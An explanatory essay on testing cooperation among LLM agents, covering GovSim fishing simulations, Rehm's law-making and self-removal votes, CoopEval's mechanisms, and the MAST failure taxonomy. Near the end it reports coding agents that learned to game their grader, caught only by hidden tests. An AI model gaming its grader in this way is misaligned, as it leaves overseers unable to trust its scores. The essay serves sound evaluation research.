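A tester's measurements can miss harm. A utility that counted only evening overloads in Alberta would have called its cheap hours a success and missed the new overloads at night. Sellers who fix prices may cooperate perfectly while their customers pay more. A tester needs to report the customers' losses separately, because adding them to the sellers' gains could hide them.

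A final check is to reverse the signal. If the owner of the ten-hour machine announces the order C, A, B, agents that follow it will give C 4 hours and A 6, and the total will fall to 16. If the total stays at 25, the agents were probably relying on their own judgement all along. Nobody should try this with real patients, but a tester can reverse the order in a simulation or swap two jobs that matter equally. Giving the two orders to separate groups is best, because agents with long-term memory may keep following the old one.

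Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a similar check on a law that would remove one agent from a simulated fishing community. Rehm kept the law and the situation the same but changed a short note in the prompt. Agents voted for their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time, depending on the note. This is strong evidence that the wording changed the votes, and it suggests that a result obtained with one wording may not hold for another.

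### GovSim and its successors

Few existing evaluations make all of these comparisons. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what the others took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month without depleting the lake, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

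One GovSim experiment isolates the effect of an information signal. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. The resource lasted four months longer on average than it did for the same agents without the sentence. This shows that the information helped, but there was no comparison group in which someone else set the agents' catches, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of command it achieved.

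*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) includes some of the comparison groups missing from this kind of test. It compares elected leaders, appointed leaders and no leaders, and finds that welfare and survival were highest under elected leaders.

Rehm lets the agents write binding laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, 75% of self-governing groups lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, against 52.5% of groups that could talk but not make laws. Both kinds of group started from the same 40 conditions. In 12 of them only the self-governing group succeeded, and in 3 only the other did. After correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm made, the difference could be due to chance, although it looks convincing by itself.

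Rehm's harshest version has a lake that shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents.

| Arrangement | Groups that lasted without starvation |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 of 40 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 of 40 |
| Laws by one "dictator" | 6 of 40 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 of 40 |
| Majority vote, with a treasury of 100 units | 11 of 40 |

If we treat the dictator as command, the groups with a treasury score 1.8 on the yardstick, but the comparison is unfair because they started with 100 units that the dictator's groups lacked. Eleven groups succeeded with a treasury and 11 with extended reasoning, but the outcomes differed more than the equal counts suggest, because Rehm's measure counts a group as successful even if it has exiled members. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had exiled somebody, whereas 10 of the 11 with a treasury kept all five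 agents.

### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compare several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They use four games in which each player gains by letting the others down, although all would do better by cooperating:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
- In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to something that benefits them all.
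- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get 5 if both name 5, but one that names 4 instead gets 6 and leaves the other with 2.

Six models played one another in every combination, three times each, with instructions to maximise their own points. The scores in the table run from 0 (what players earn if nobody cooperates) to 1 (what they earn if everyone does). The last column gives an estimate of what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

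| Addition to the game | How it works | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players choose once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players usually meet again and see recent rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Players change partners and see each new partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Longer reputation | The record also covers the partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
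| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the longer form of reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation among rational players. Everyone refusing to cooperate also remains an equilibrium in each case, so the proof shows only that cooperation is possible. In the experiment with models, the four mechanisms differed widely in how much cooperation they produced. Giving players more of their partners' history didn't help, and may have hurt.

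This scale closely resembles the yardstick if the command is an order to cooperate. Players score 0.07 without any addition, so contracts score (0.80 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or about 0.79, on the yardstick. But nobody actually commanded a group, and a score of 1 assumes perfect obedience. Models also benefited very unequally from contracts, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56.

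*CoopEval* tells us more about agreements than about steering, because the players write the contracts and mediators' plans themselves and vote on which to use. No outside steerer sets a price or a priority. The two most successful additions bind the players once they have agreed, while reputation, which only gives them information, did worst. The players were told to be selfish, so this ranking may not hold for agents that share a goal.

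### Sorting the failures

Evaluators can tell from a score that a group of agents failed, but not how. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Their scheme, MAST, covers faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes and poor checking of results. Typical failures are repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.

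MAST can help a steerer find out why agents didn't respond to a good signal, but it is much less useful for detecting a bad one. When the price of 2.1 leaves the machine idle for half its hours, A and C are right not to buy and B is right to buy, so a reader of the record might find no failure.

MAST also comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central organiser, according to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). Agents that belong to different principals can fail in ways it doesn't cover. For example, one agent may never discover that another could do the job.

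A failure label doesn't show what caused a run to fail. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking distinguished the two better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Anyone using MAST to improve a signal should therefore label successful runs as well.

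Finding rare failures takes a large sample. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category and about 81% of the labels, but finding nearly all the labels took 2,000 runs. Poor information sharing was among the slowest to appear, so someone steering agents who reads only a few dozen records could miss this problem, which a better signal would fix.

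### Ways a good test can mislead

Simulated users usually follow a script, so they can't learn to exaggerate their requests as real users might. Testers could let the simulated users revise their requests after seeing who got what.

The software that runs a test can also cause failures that look like poor coordination. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic test, the software retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the 120 runs in which GPT-5.6-terra agents had no messaging. At least 63 urgent patients then called an agent that no longer answered, and none of them got an appointment in time. Without messaging, no other model's team left a call unanswered, so part of the GPT-5.6-terra team's poor result was not due to the lack of messaging.

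Models often judge the results, but their reliability varies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, human experts using MAST agreed with each other at 0.88, and a model judge agreed with them at 0.77. In GovSim, one of the researchers checked a model's labels for 100 messages and agreed with 72%. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several model judges could disagree about why the same run had failed. Sometimes the judge is also one of the models being tested, as in *CoopEval*, where GPT-5.2 both played and classified the players' reasons. Wherever possible, the main score should come from a program that counts what happened, as it does in all of these cooperation tests.

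Many tests fill a group with copies of one model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes GovSim's five agents as separate instances of the same model. Such a group may cooperate because its members reason alike, and may stop cooperating when an agent with other aims joins. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. Repeating a run with the same model doesn't remove this problem. Rehm's 40 runs per arrangement came from only eight models, and self-government helped with five of those models when fish were plentiful.

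Agents may also adapt to the measure. In *CoopEval*'s last column, cooperation rose as users switched to the models that earned more. That is encouraging, but users could only choose among six fixed models, none of which learned new behavior. Bakker's coding agents did learn to game their grader, and only hidden tests revealed it. Anyone who rewards agents for a score should judge the result partly by a measure the agents can't see.

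Developers publish few tests of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents on the market. Only four had their own system card, a document describing a system's tests and risks, and for 25 the developers disclosed no internal safety results. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two multi-agent benchmarks among the hundreds that popular leaderboards tracked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents that pass every test alone can still fail together, often only after the problem has had time to spread. It recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and running them for many rounds in a controlled setting. For now, an organisation that wants to know how its agents will respond to a price or a priority order will usually have to run such tests itself.
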